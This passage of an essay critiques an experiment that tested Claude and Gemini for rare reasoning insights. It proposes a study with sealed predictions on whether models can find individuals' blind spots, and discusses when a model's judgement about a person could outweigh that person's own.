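In *Discovering Our Blind Spots and Cognitive Biases in AI Research and Alignment*, Williams reports giving Claude and Gemini scenarios containing uncommon errors of reasoning and asking them to challenge the hidden assumptions. Both found the standard problems but, in his judgement, produced no rare insights. When he showed them the errors they had missed and asked them to try again, they mostly refined their earlier answers. Williams concludes that AI systems reflect human blind spots, and that giving them more information isn't enough to change this.

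The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion. Williams doesn't report how many scenarios he used, which versions of the models he tested, or how he decided that an insight was rare. If he alone judged this, he may have counted any point a model found as conventional. He also reports no human comparison. He argues that very few people have such insights, so most people would presumably have failed too.

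The second round is particularly hard to interpret because a model that has a list of the errors it missed will naturally revise its answer to include them. That revision is weak evidence that the model could find something new in a fresh case.

The scenarios also concern what a research field overlooks. A field leaves a public record of papers and rejected ideas, whereas much of the evidence about Nina is in other people's memories. Even a well-run version of this experiment would not show whether a model could find one person's blind spots.

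### A test with sealed predictions

A short literature search found no study that asked a model to identify what particular people cannot see in themselves and then checked its answers against anything except those people's opinions, though such a study may exist. The methods for one are already available, since Vazire and Mehl compared self-ratings, other people's ratings and recorded behaviour nearly two decades ago.

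Researchers could start with 200 volunteers who have used a chatbot for at least a year and agree to share their conversations. For each volunteer, a model would write a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "In the next six months, Nina will wait more than two weeks before telling her manager about at least half of her serious problems" rather than "Nina avoids conflict." Friends or colleagues would write the same kind of prediction without seeing the model's. The researchers would add some generic statements, then date and seal everything so that nobody could reinterpret a prediction later.

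Next, the volunteers would consider predictions from all these sources, mixed together and unlabelled, and say whether each would come true for them. Only predictions they rejected after thinking about them would count as possible blind spots. This step would exclude findings like Westfall's, where the person already partly knew. It could also change how people behave, which is one reason not to tell them which prediction came from the model.

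Six months later, people who didn't know where each prediction came from would check it against work records, recordings or observations. They would also check how well it fit a stranger of similar age and occupation. Some invented results show why this comparison is essential.

| Source of the prediction | True of the volunteer | True of a similar stranger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic statement | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
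| Model | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Friend | 55% | 30% | 25 points |

The generic statements come true most often but contain no information about the volunteer. The friends' predictions come true least often but contain the most information about the volunteer. If each percentage came from 200 predictions, the model's 8-point difference could still be due to chance, but the friends' 25-point difference almost certainly could not.

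A second round a year later would show whether the patterns last. Researchers could also give some models only the chat record and others the friends' accounts as well. If the models with both did much better, the main obstacle would be evidence missing from the chat record. If they did no better, the problem would more likely be the models' inferences.

Researchers can't always determine a person's motives from their behaviour. Nina may hide problems because she fears blame or because she is too proud to ask for help, and both would produce the same delays. Researchers would need situations where the two motives lead to different actions, such as a problem that is plainly somebody else's fault. If she reports it at once, fear of blame becomes the better explanation.

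### Overruling people about themselves

An employer, therapist or app that replaces Nina's answers to yes-or-no questions about herself with a model's will gain accuracy only if the model is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. None of the studies above measured how often the model is right in those cases, and it can't be worked out from a correlation with self-ratings.

The answer probably differs by trait. Vazire found that people judged their own feelings, such as anxiety, more accurately than their friends did, so a model would have weak grounds for insisting that Nina is anxious when she says she isn't. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity, which is a reason to ask Nina's friends about those traits. A model would have to show that it can match their accuracy.

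The model also can't use her denial to determine whether its account is correct, because people deny both true and false accounts of their blind spots. If 90% of people would deny a true account and 90% would deny a false one, a denial is no evidence either way. A system that treated her denial as further proof could never detect its own mistake.

A model can still raise a possibility without overruling anyone. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people did better with relevant quotations than with the AI's verdict. A chatbot could similarly show Nina the dated messages in which she mentioned a problem and the later ones in which her manager found out, and let her judge. She could ask a former colleague whether the pattern looks familiar, or keep a record for three months of when she learns of each problem and when she reports it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this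 works for self-knowledge. It may take repeated feedback, since in Vazire's experience small doses hardly change how people see themselves.
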